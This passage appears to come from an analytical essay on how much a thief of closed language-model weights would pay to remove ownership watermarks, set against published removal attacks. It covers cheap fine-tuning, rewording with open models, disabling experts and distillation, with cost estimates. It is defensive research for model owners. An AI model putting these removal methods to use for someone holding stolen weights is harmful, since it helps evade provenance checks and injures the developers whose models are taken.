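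The gap between a distilled model and free ones also shrinks while the thief is working. The thief has to collect answers, train the student and test it, and in the meantime someone may publish a free model that is just as good. Some open-weight developers may already have paid for distillation, in which case anyone who downloads their models gets the benefit without the cost or the risk.

Distilling makes the most sense for a company with one narrow task. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation works best on a specific task. The 20,000 program repairs in the earlier example would contain 100 million tokens and cost $2,000 at the assumed price. A small reseller who wants to match a closed model at everything would need millions of dollars and a research team.

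Leaving distillation out of the calculation is the cautious choice for the owner. The thief can always fall back on the free model, so a distilled alternative can only raise A and lower B. If the owner ignores distillation, the mark will at worst be somewhat stronger than necessary, but it will be too weak if the owner counts on distillation and is wrong.

Defences against distillation could also raise B by weakening the next free models, if Chinese developers depend on Claude's reasoning as much as Anthropic believes.

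## Turning the capability gap into money

The spending limit, B, is a sum of money, but owners measure the gap between a stolen model and its best substitute in test points or months. Converting points into dollars takes a lot of guesswork. One customer may value two models that score 90 and 93 equally, while another would pay several times as much for the better one.

### Why a small gap can be worth a lot

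Long tasks magnify small differences in accuracy. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 60.5% of these tasks (0.99⁵⁰), and one that is right 98% of the time will finish about 36.4%, so a one-point gap on single steps becomes a 24-point gap on whole tasks.

How much extra a customer would pay for the better model also depends on the value of the task. If the better model raises the chance of success by Δ, success is worth W dollars, and the task uses m million tokens, the customer should pay at most ΔW/m extra per million tokens. For example, if a finished 50-step task is worth $2 and uses 100,000 tokens, the 24-point difference is worth 48 cents a task, or $4.80 per million tokens. If a chatbot reply is worth 10 cents and uses 2,000 tokens, a one-point difference is worth a tenth of a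 cent a reply, or 50 cents per million tokens. If both models always finish a customer's tasks, the customer should pay nothing extra.

A model can score close to the best on tests and still be too weak for a job. Cloutier and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 only 12 points behind OpenAI's o1 on their combined score, but they write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely too sweeping. They contrast R1 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of much of the coding and other work that customers pay Anthropic for. If a job requires a minimum ability that only the stolen model has, the free model is worth nothing for that job. Once a free model reaches that minimum, most of the stolen model's advantage may disappear, even if the stolen model still scores higher.

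Someone with the best model can also earn more because it is the best, even if its lead is small. For example, if a software company pays a reward to whoever reports a bug first, someone with a slightly better model may collect most of the rewards.

### What customers paid in 2025

The most detailed evidence on prices comes from Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*. They collected daily data from the marketplace OpenRouter between May and September 2025 on how many tokens each model processed and what each provider charged. They matched the models to their scores on science, coding and general-knowledge tests, and to ratings from people who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. They estimated revenue by multiplying each model's tokens by the lowest price on offer.

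Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue. The average price per million input tokens, weighted by use, was $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Yet open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

The open model Qwen3 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions, by 75% to 67%, and on coding, by 52% to 46%. Qwen3 cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, but GPT-4.1 was far more popular. After allowing for differences in price and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models got between 63% and 88% less use than closed ones. This doesn't prove that openness put customers off, because the models also differed in reputation, reliability and other ways.

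Nagle and Yue then simulated moving every customer of a closed model to an open model that was both better and cheaper, where one existed. Total spending fell by between 57% and 80%, depending on the test and on how they chose the replacement.

This is discouraging for a thief because customers were paying a large premium even though the cheaper models scored higher on these tests. Either the tests missed something customers valued, or customers were paying for something that isn't in the weights.

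OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market, and its data leave out chatbot subscriptions and models that companies run privately. Its users also chose a service that makes switching models easy, so they are probably more willing than most to try open ones. Nagle and Yue therefore expect the rest of the market to underuse open models even more.

### The move to open models in 2026

Customers have since moved much of their work to open models. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, according to a Mozilla count reported by Tom's Hardware. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but the investor Tunguz also reported high usage, putting their share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69% in June.

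A lead in tokens isn't necessarily a lead in customers, because open models do a lot of coding and automated work, in which a single task can use a huge number of tokens. According to Business Standard's account of Mozilla's July report, closed models still received more requests, with Google alone accounting for 28.7%.

It is not a lead in revenue either. Mozilla says open models account for about a third of use but only 4% of revenue. However, the 4% matches Nagle and Yue's figure for mid-2025, when open models' share of use was closer to a fifth. More recent figures come from Vercel, an American company whose AI Gateway connects its customers' software to many developers' models. The last column of this table shows the ratio of the average price of closed models' tokens to that of open models' tokens, as implied by their shares of tokens and spending.

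| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Closed price ÷ open price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June | 29% | under 4% | about 10 |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% | about 6 |
| August | 56% | 14% | about 8 |
| September | 71% | 23% | about 8 |

The June figures are from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), and the July figures are from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports the August figures in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, and an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, reports the September figures.

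The ratio is close to that in Nagle and Yue's data, where closed models cost about eight times as much as open ones. Customers still pay a large premium for closed models, but on a shrinking share of their tokens.

These averages don't show what a customer would pay for a better model on the same job. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, concludes that closed models are used for high-value tasks and open ones for large volumes of lower-value work. A company might use an expensive closed model to design a program and a cheap open one to sort its email, but it wouldn't pay eight times as much to have the closed model sort the email.

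The premium also depends on competing closed models. In June, Anthropic took 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway with 32% of the tokens. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* reports that its share of spending had fallen to about 32% in Vercel's November index. On 30 November, OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Google's new Gemini 4 Neon had matched Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 on a coding comparison at about half the cost per task (Gigazine's *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に*). Someone selling access to a stolen copy of Opus 5.5 would have to compete with Neon as well as the free models.

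### How much of the premium a thief could earn

Nagle and Yue list several reasons why customers might pay extra for a closed model that scores no better on tests. The tests may miss qualities such as reliability or style. Companies may have adapted their software to one model and not want to adapt it to another. They may also want a supplier they can sue, worry about the security of an unfamiliar one, or choose an established one to avoid blame if something goes wrong.

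A thief gets the model's reliability and style along with the weights. Customers who have adapted their software to Claude could also switch to a stolen copy with few changes, but the thief would have to tell them it was Claude. The other reasons all make a stolen copy harder to sell. A company that wants a supplier it can sue won't buy from an anonymous reseller, and one that worries about sending its data to an unfamiliar provider will worry more about sending it to a criminal.

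Business customers also pay for support, and a reseller in hiding can't offer much of it. According to Business Standard's account of Mozilla's July report, 67% of AI projects with support from an established supplier went into regular use, compared with 33% of those that companies built entirely themselves. Companies that pay for support may be better organised, so support may not account for the whole difference.

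The thief could make up for these disadvantages by charging less. *State of AI* found that, across different models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, which suggests a discount wouldn't help much. Discounts on the same model had a much larger effect. When OpenAI cut the prices of two models, Terra and Luna, for about three weeks in the summer of 2026, daily use rose 5.6 times for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Nearly a third of the customers who tried a discounted model kept using one. These discounts are a closer comparison for a thief selling a well-known model cheaply, although OpenAI's customers knew and trusted the seller.

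A thief who discounts a stolen model can quickly lose its price premium over open models, though. In July, Claude Opus 5 cost $25 per million output tokens. A thief who offered it at half price would charge $12.50, less than the $15 most providers charged for the open model Kimi K3. The thief would then have to sell more tokens than a provider of Kimi K3 to gain anything from the theft.

A company that wants the model for its own product doesn't have to find buyers, but it can usually buy access lawfully. If it spends $100,000 a month on a closed model, stealing the weights saves it at most that much each month, minus what it pays for chips to run them. If a free model catches up after four months, the company saves at most $400,000 in total. Only a company that the developer refuses to serve would gain more than the price of access.

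### An illustrative estimate

For a reseller, a simple estimate of the gain from stealing a model, compared with offering the best open one, is

**gain = extra margin per million tokens × millions of tokens per month × months of lead**

The extra margin is the additional profit on each million tokens. The two cases below are illustrations and don't describe real thieves.

- A small reseller sells one trillion tokens a month at an extra margin of $0.50 per million for four months, and gains $2 million.
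- A large reseller sells five trillion tokens a month at an extra margin of $5 per million for eight months, and gains $200 million.

These volumes are small for the industry. Clubic reports that over 100 trillion tokens a month pass through Vercel's gateway. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks AI processes more than 40 trillion a day. At that rate, it would process the large reseller's monthly traffic in about three hours.

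Both resellers are large for operations in hiding. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each weight it uses. If the stolen model uses as many weights per token as Kimi K3 and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the small reseller needs about 200 chips running day and night and the large one about 1,000. Both would need more in practice, because chips are less efficient when generating text than when processing input. A reseller with 1,000 chips has landlords, suppliers and many customers, any of whom might expose it.

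The large reseller gains 100 times as much as the small one because all three inputs are higher. Changing them one at a time from the small case shows how much each contributes:

| Change to the small case | Gain |
|---|---:|
| None | $2 million |
| Lead of 8 months instead of 4 | $4 million |
| 5 trillion tokens a month instead of 1 trillion | $10 million |
| Extra margin of $5 instead of $0.50 | $20 million |

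A 10% error in any input changes the gain by 10%. The margin adds the most uncertainty because it is the hardest input to estimate.

The lead may matter even less than the table suggests, because customers often leave before a free model catches up. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports that use of a typical model on Vercel's gateway peaks within four weeks of launch and that models have a half-life of about six weeks. If sales halved every six weeks, the small reseller would gain about $0.9 million instead of $2 million, and the large one about $49 million instead of $200 million. Doubling the lead from four months to eight would then increase the gain by only 13%.

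Vercel's data may exaggerate how quickly customers leave, since its gateway's main purpose is to make switching easy, as Clubic points out. But four in five of the teams that switched moved to a newer model. A developer can keep its customers by releasing a new version, while a thief has no newer model to offer.

### Checking the assumed margins

Prices from July 2026 give some idea of whether $0.50 and $5 are realistic. Tunguz put Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, Opus 5 at $25, and Google's leading Gemini model at $12.

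| Closed model | Price per million output tokens | Difference from Kimi K3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | +$35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | +$10 |
| Google's leading Gemini model | $12 | −$3 |

The figure for Fable is consistent with Mozilla's finding that the best open model cost 30% as much.

The differences in output price are much larger than $5, but most tokens are input, which is cheaper. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens. If the two Claude models' input prices had the same ratio to Kimi's as their output prices did, Fable cost $10 and Opus $5. With nine input tokens for every output token, the average price per million is then $14 for Fable, $7 for Opus and $4.20 for Kimi. The premium over Kimi is $9.80 for Fable and $2.80 for Opus.

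A margin of $5 is therefore plausible for a thief who can sell one of the most expensive models at close to full price, but $0.50 is more realistic for one who has to offer a large discount. A thief who stole the Gemini model might have a margin of zero or less, even if the model was better than Kimi K3.

The full price difference is extra margin only if the two models cost about the same to run. Nagle and Yue attribute most of the difference to competition, because many companies can offer the same open model while the developer controls the price of a closed one. But if the stolen model cost $2 more per million tokens to run, the large reseller's extra margin would fall from $5 to $3 per million tokens, and its gain would fall from $200 million to $120 million.

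Prices also change quickly. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 23.2% in August, the month open models first processed most of the tokens. Newer models have replaced all those in the table, and Gemini 4 Neon has made expensive rivals harder to sell. An owner should use current prices and compare the stolen model with the cheapest closed rival as well as the best open model. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open models can limit what developers charge even without winning many customers. If so, the next good open release could reduce the premium before anyone switches to it.

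### From the gain to the spending limit

The reseller's gain is an estimate of V − A, the value of the stolen model minus that of the best alternative. To get B, the owner subtracts the damage from removal and the remaining legal risk, then checks whether the expected penalty sets a lower limit.

Removing a watermark can be expensive even if it damages the model only slightly, because the thief is paid only for the model's lead over open-weight models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If removal reduced Fable's score by 1%, Fable would lose almost 4 points, or about 12% of its lead. If the premium is proportional to the lead, the thief would lose about 12% of the premium.

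Suppose the owner has a 40% chance of catching a reseller who leaves the watermark in place and a 5% chance of catching one who removes it. Being caught would cost the small reseller $10 million and the large one $100 million. These figures are also illustrative.

| | Small reseller | Large reseller |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gain over the best open model | $2 million | $200 million |
| Damage from removal, d | $0.24 million | $24 million |
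| Remaining legal risk, qL | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Alternative term | $1.26 million | $171 million |
| Penalty term | $3.26 million | $11 million |
| B | $1.26 million | $11 million |

The large reseller gains 100 times as much from the theft but would pay only about nine times as much for removal. The expected penalty for running the marked copy, pL, is $40 million, so this reseller could leave the mark in and still net $160 million.

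The penalty term is the smaller of the two whenever the gain is greater than pL, so an owner can compare the gain with pL before spending much effort on market research. For the small reseller, pL is $4 million and the gain is $2 million, so B depends directly on prices and sales. For the large reseller, a higher gain lowers B because the same damage to the model costs more, and B would be zero if the gain rose to $292 million.

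With these assumptions, a thief who would lose $100 million if caught will never pay more than about $30 million for removal. B reaches that maximum only when the gain is $40 million. An owner who can't estimate the market value of the lead can use this maximum instead, but it is only as accurate as the estimate of the penalty. If being caught would cost the thief $300 million, the maximum rises to about $90 million.

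## Comparing the spending limit with the cost of removal

A watermark holds against a particular thief if every way of removing it costs that thief more than the spending limit, B. In the earlier illustration, B was $1.26 million for the small reseller. For the large one it was $11 million, because removal would save $35 million in expected punishment but do $24 million of damage to the model. Researchers who test removal report how often the owner's test fails afterwards, how much usefulness the model loses and sometimes how much training the attack took, but they rarely give a price. An owner must convert these results into money to compare them with B.

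### Marks that identify a model

Most removal research concerns marks that let an owner recognise a copy by querying it. *Neural Dehydration* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested ten such marks on classifiers and erased all of them, while keeping at least 90% of each model's usefulness. The attack needed less than 2% of the training data, and none for five of the schemes. Earlier attacks that trained a replacement from the stolen model had needed over 30%. These marks therefore fell well short of the retraining standard.

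Marks on language models have done little better. Nasery and colleagues attacked ten schemes on models with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. For eight schemes, they made all of the owner's test queries fail, though for some of these, 5% to 10% of queries still succeeded when the owner accepted looser matches. For EditMF, which plants facts about invented novels, 94% of queries failed, and for a scheme that plants a statistical pattern in answers on one subject, 65% failed. Most of the attacks reduced the model's usefulness by less than 10%, and several barely reduced it.

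A thief who makes 94% of queries fail has less than a 94% chance of escaping, because one correct answer about an invented novel is already strong evidence of copying. If the owner has planted 16 facts and each has an independent 6% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.94¹⁶, or about 63%. The true chance is probably lower, because an attack that hides one planted fact tends to hide the others. For the statistical scheme, Nasery and colleagues point out that the owner can strengthen the evidence by asking more questions, though the thief might then work out their subject and block it.

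The statistical scheme was the hardest to defeat, but a mark of this kind can make the owner's model write worse. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* re-examined a mark that its designers had planted in a model's French. The model's accuracy on French tests fell only from 64% to 61%. But when it wrote stories, perplexity, which measures how hard text is for a language model to predict, rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and another language model's rating of the stories fell by half. Weakening the mark improved the writing, but perplexity was still more than twice the original at the weakest setting that the owner could reliably detect.

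### What direct removal costs

The computing for direct removal can cost very little. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed three kinds of fingerprint from three 7-billion-weight models, using 900 training examples. The owner's success rate in detecting the fingerprint fell from 100% to 0% in every case. After removal, perplexity was higher for one kind of fingerprint and lower for the other two.

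If each example has 500 tokens, one pass through all 900 would cost about four cents at the chip prices used earlier, or about 60 cents for a model the size of Kimi K3. A real attack would need several passes and many chips to hold the model, but the 60-cent cost would have to be about two million times higher to reach the small reseller's limit. The main expense is therefore skilled labour. Even if that came to $100,000, removal would be well within both resellers' budgets.

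Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker would spend less than 10% of the original training cost. For a model that cost $78 million to train, the limit would be $7.8 million, which is too high for the small reseller and too low for the large one. They also built a component that, once trained, can remove fingerprints from several models. If someone shared a tool like this, later thieves would pay almost nothing for removal. But they made theirs from the unmarked base model, which a thief who stole a marked closed model wouldn't have.

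Damage to the model can cost a thief much more than the computing needed to remove the watermark. The earlier values of B are based on removal lowering Claude Fable 5.2's score by 1%, which is about 12% of its lead over the best free model. A 5% drop would erase about 59% of that lead. For the small reseller, the damage would rise from $0.24 million to about $1.2 million, and B would fall from $1.26 million to about $0.3 million. The large reseller would lose about $119 million to save $35 million in expected punishment, so it would leave the watermark in.

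An attack that looks nearly harmless in a research paper could therefore take away most of the thief's reason for stealing the model. This conversion is rough, since a 5% loss on a few tests may not mean a 5% loss on a broad index. A thief would also look for an attack that does almost no damage, and Nasery and colleagues found several.

All of these prices are extrapolated from small models. On a large model, removal could be harder, or the thief could find it easier to repair the damage afterwards.

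### Marks that the weights carry into text

OpenStamp, OpenMark and WoE are recent marks with a different purpose. The developer changes the weights so that the model's ordinary text contains a statistical pattern, which the owner can look for without querying the thief's copy. Results for these marks show how durable a signal in the weights can be, but not how well a trigger and its secret answer would survive.

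OpenStamp puts its signal in the layer that turns the model's internal calculations into scores for each token. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (*OpenStamp*, 2026) replaced that layer and trained a new one. After 800 million tokens of training, the new model was almost useless, with a perplexity of 351.7 compared with 15.1 for the watermarked model.

Training a model with 7 billion weights on 800 million tokens costs at most about $70 at the same chip prices. The experiment therefore shows that one crude method fails on a small budget, which leaves open whether a thief with $1 million would fail. Ordinary fine-tuning was more effective. About 60 million tokens of it, which would cost about $5, made every mark that Bakshi and colleagues tested harder to detect, though OpenStamp faded the least.

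In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained their mark, OpenMark, to resist this kind of fading. It lasted longer than earlier marks but still lost much of its strength. They also averaged the marked weights with those of the unmarked model, which weakened the signal. Someone who has stolen a closed model usually can't average the weights this way, because the owner keeps the unmarked version private.

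WoE watermarks mixture-of-experts models by hiding a signal in three of a model's many experts. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) reports an average detection rate of 92.5% for marked texts of 300 tokens. A thief who doesn't know which experts carry the mark could disable all the candidate experts. This removed the mark in two models, but it lowered their accuracy by 5.3 and 6.0 percentage points and more than doubled their perplexity.

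The table shows how often the owner could still detect these marks after other changes. The last column is the approximate share of unmarked texts that the test would wrongly flag.

| Study | Change | Texts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bakshi and colleagues | Another model rewords the text | 79–91% | 1% |
| Xue and colleagues | 300 steps of fine-tuning | 70% | 5% |
| Xue and colleagues | 1,500 steps of fine-tuning | 37% | 5% |
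| Xue and colleagues | Equal average with unmarked model | 57% | 5% |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | 1,000 steps of fine-tuning | 60–66% | 1% |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | Small open model rewords the text | 35–57% | 1% |

These percentages are for single texts, and an owner who can collect many texts from one service is much more likely to detect a stolen model. If the test flags 35% of marked texts and 1% of others, it should flag about 17 of 50 texts from a stolen model, compared with one or none from a model that wasn't stolen. A reseller who has cut detection to 35% per text is therefore still easy to identify. A state that publishes one short article is much harder to identify, since WoE detects only about half of marked texts at 100 tokens even before anyone tries to remove the watermark.

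Neither the failed $70 attempt nor the $5 fine-tuning run measured the cost of hiding a whole service from its owner. That cost is probably higher than either figure, but nobody has shown that it exceeds B.

### How open models help with removal

A better free model lowers B, but it also gives the thief a better tool for removing the mark.

A thief can run free models beside the marked one and combine their answers. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, using two free models against three kinds of fingerprint. The better of their two methods made every fingerprint query fail. Across six tests, the combination was at least as accurate as the best single model in it. Ordinary fine-tuning removed none of the fingerprints.

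But the helper models in these experiments were about as good as the watermarked models, or better, so a thief who had them would have had little reason to steal. The results don't show how much quality the thief would lose if the helper models were six months behind the watermarked ones.

Running extra models also costs money for as long as the service operates. If the stolen model and its two helper models are all the size of Kimi K3, the small reseller would need about 400 more chips, which would cost about $3.5 million over four months. That is more than the $2 million it would gain from stealing the model. Smaller helper models would be cheaper but might lower the quality of the answers.

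Having one free model reword each reply would be cheaper. The second model would handle only a small part of the traffic, because there are nine input tokens for every output token, and the small reseller would pay about $350,000 over four months. Nasery and colleagues excluded this attack because they assumed the thief had no second model of equal quality. Rewording with a slightly worse model would lose some quality, but the loss should shrink as free models improve.

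### Distillation from stolen weights

The thief can also train a free model on the stolen model's outputs and sell access to the free one. This is distillation, but holding the weights gives the thief big advantages over someone who can only send queries. The owner can't close the thief's account, hide the model's reasoning or charge for its answers, and the thief can see the model's probability for every token.

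The 65 billion tokens of answers discussed earlier cost $1.3 million at list price. Generating them with a stolen model the size of Kimi K3 would cost about $28,000 in computing if the chips ran at full efficiency, or $280,000 at a tenth of that efficiency. Training the student model once would add about $85,000. Staff and failed attempts could easily cost more than the computing.

As with distillation through queries, a trigger mark is unlikely to survive unless the training data happens to include the secret questions and answers (*FPEdit*, 2025). Making the mark harder to erase from the weights won't help against a thief who trains a different model instead of using those weights. The cost of distillation therefore limits how much protection a stronger trigger mark can provide.

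Marks in ordinary text are more likely to survive. When te Lintelo and colleagues trained an open Llama model on text from two WoE-marked models, they could still detect the mark in 79% and 81% of the students' texts. The students were 2.4 and 3.1 points less accurate than their teachers. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) found that a student can inherit a fingerprint that affects a whole subject, even if little of its training data is on that subject.

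A mark that students can learn may be weaker in other ways. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) compared two marks on models that control robots. The mark its designers had chosen for security disappeared in the students, so the owner's test did no better than chance. The other mark, which was more repetitive, partly survived, but it offered fewer possible secret keys and less protection against forgery.

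An inherited watermark also doesn't show whether the training data came from stolen weights or ordinary queries, unless the developer's public service uses a different key.

### Whether B or the removal cost falls faster

A thief can choose between removing the mark directly and transferring the stolen model's advantage into an open model. Ignoring differences in damage and risk, the cost that an owner should compare with B is

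**removal cost = min(cost of direct removal, cost of transfer)**

Transfer includes distilling the stolen model into an open model and using an open model to reword the stolen model's replies. Both usually get cheaper as the gap between the two models closes, because the open model has less to learn in distillation and does less damage when it rewords an answer. A narrow gap therefore lowers both the spending limit B and the cost of removal.

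In the earlier example, the stolen model was worth 100 units, the free one was worth 85, and B was 10. Removing the mark directly cost 12, which is more than B. Suppose the thief can also distil the stolen model for 7, closing 80% of the gap and leaving an expected penalty of 2. The thief would pay up to 0.8 × 15 − 2 = 10 for this, and it costs only 7, so the mark fails.

The table shows what happens as the free model improves. In one case distillation always costs 7, and in the other its cost shrinks in proportion to the gap.

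| Gap in value | Most the thief would pay | Fixed cost | Proportional cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 | 4.7 |
| 7.5 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 2.3 |

Distillation stops being worthwhile once the gap falls below about 11 if the cost is fixed, or below 6 if it is proportional. A mark that costs only 1 to remove directly would also fail until the gap fell below 6. A weak mark is therefore sufficient only when the gap is so narrow that the thief gains almost nothing from the stolen model.

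Either pattern is plausible. The thief needs engineers, chips and trial runs however small the gap is, which makes the cost closer to fixed. The last abilities to transfer may also be the hardest. But a better student may need fewer examples, and thieves can reuse other people's methods and software.

The existing experiments can't settle this. Fu and colleagues didn't vary how far their helpers lagged behind the marked model. Te Lintelo and colleagues report accuracy losses relative to the teachers, so these figures don't show how much Llama gained from the training.

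An owner could find out by transferring one closed model's abilities into open models of different ages. Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would suit this because they come from the same developer and have successively smaller gaps. For each one, the owner would estimate B and measure the cost of closing half the gap. The owner would also have each model reword the stolen model's replies, then measure the quality and detection rate of the reworded text. If B halved between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro while the cost of transfer fell by only a tenth, the narrower gap would make a given mark more secure. If both halved, the mark would be no more secure than before.

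### Setting the target

A robustness target should name the thief, the best alternative and the date, and give a range for B and the cheapest known removal. For the small reseller, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Thief | Anonymous reseller selling one trillion tokens a month |
| Best alternative | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Date | 3 December 2026 |
| Range for B | $0.8 million to $3.0 million |
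| Cheapest known removal | About $100,000, mostly labour |

The range of spending limits is based on a lead of three to nine months and the earlier assumptions about prices, damage and punishment. The removal cost is a guess based on attacks on small models. If the guess is right, a watermark like those Zhang and colleagues tested would fail at every spending limit in the range.

The owner should aim for the top of the range, because it can't strengthen the mark in a stolen copy if open releases slow down. If several kinds of thief are plausible, the highest B sets the target. The owner can leave out a state that expects nobody to test its copy. Removal would save that state nothing and might damage the model, so its B is zero, or negative if there is any damage.

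To check a mark against this target, the owner could give several teams the marked weights, the best open models and $3 million each. Without the open models, the teams could test only direct removal. They should report both the resulting model's quality and whether the owner's test still detects the mark, since a removal that costs $100,000 but destroys the model's lead is no use to the reseller. If no team succeeds, the mark has passed a serious test, though a thief might still find a cheaper method.

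If a team does remove the watermark cheaply, the owner can try a stronger one, as long as it doesn't make the model noticeably worse for customers. Beyond that point, the owner would do better to spend the money on protecting the weights.

The owner should repeat the assessment after every major open release, and whenever somebody publishes a cheaper attack. Suppose a new open model reduces the top of the range from $3 million to $1 million. The owner shouldn't lower the target for the next closed model until the teams have tried removing the watermark again with the help of the new open model, which may have made removal cheaper too.
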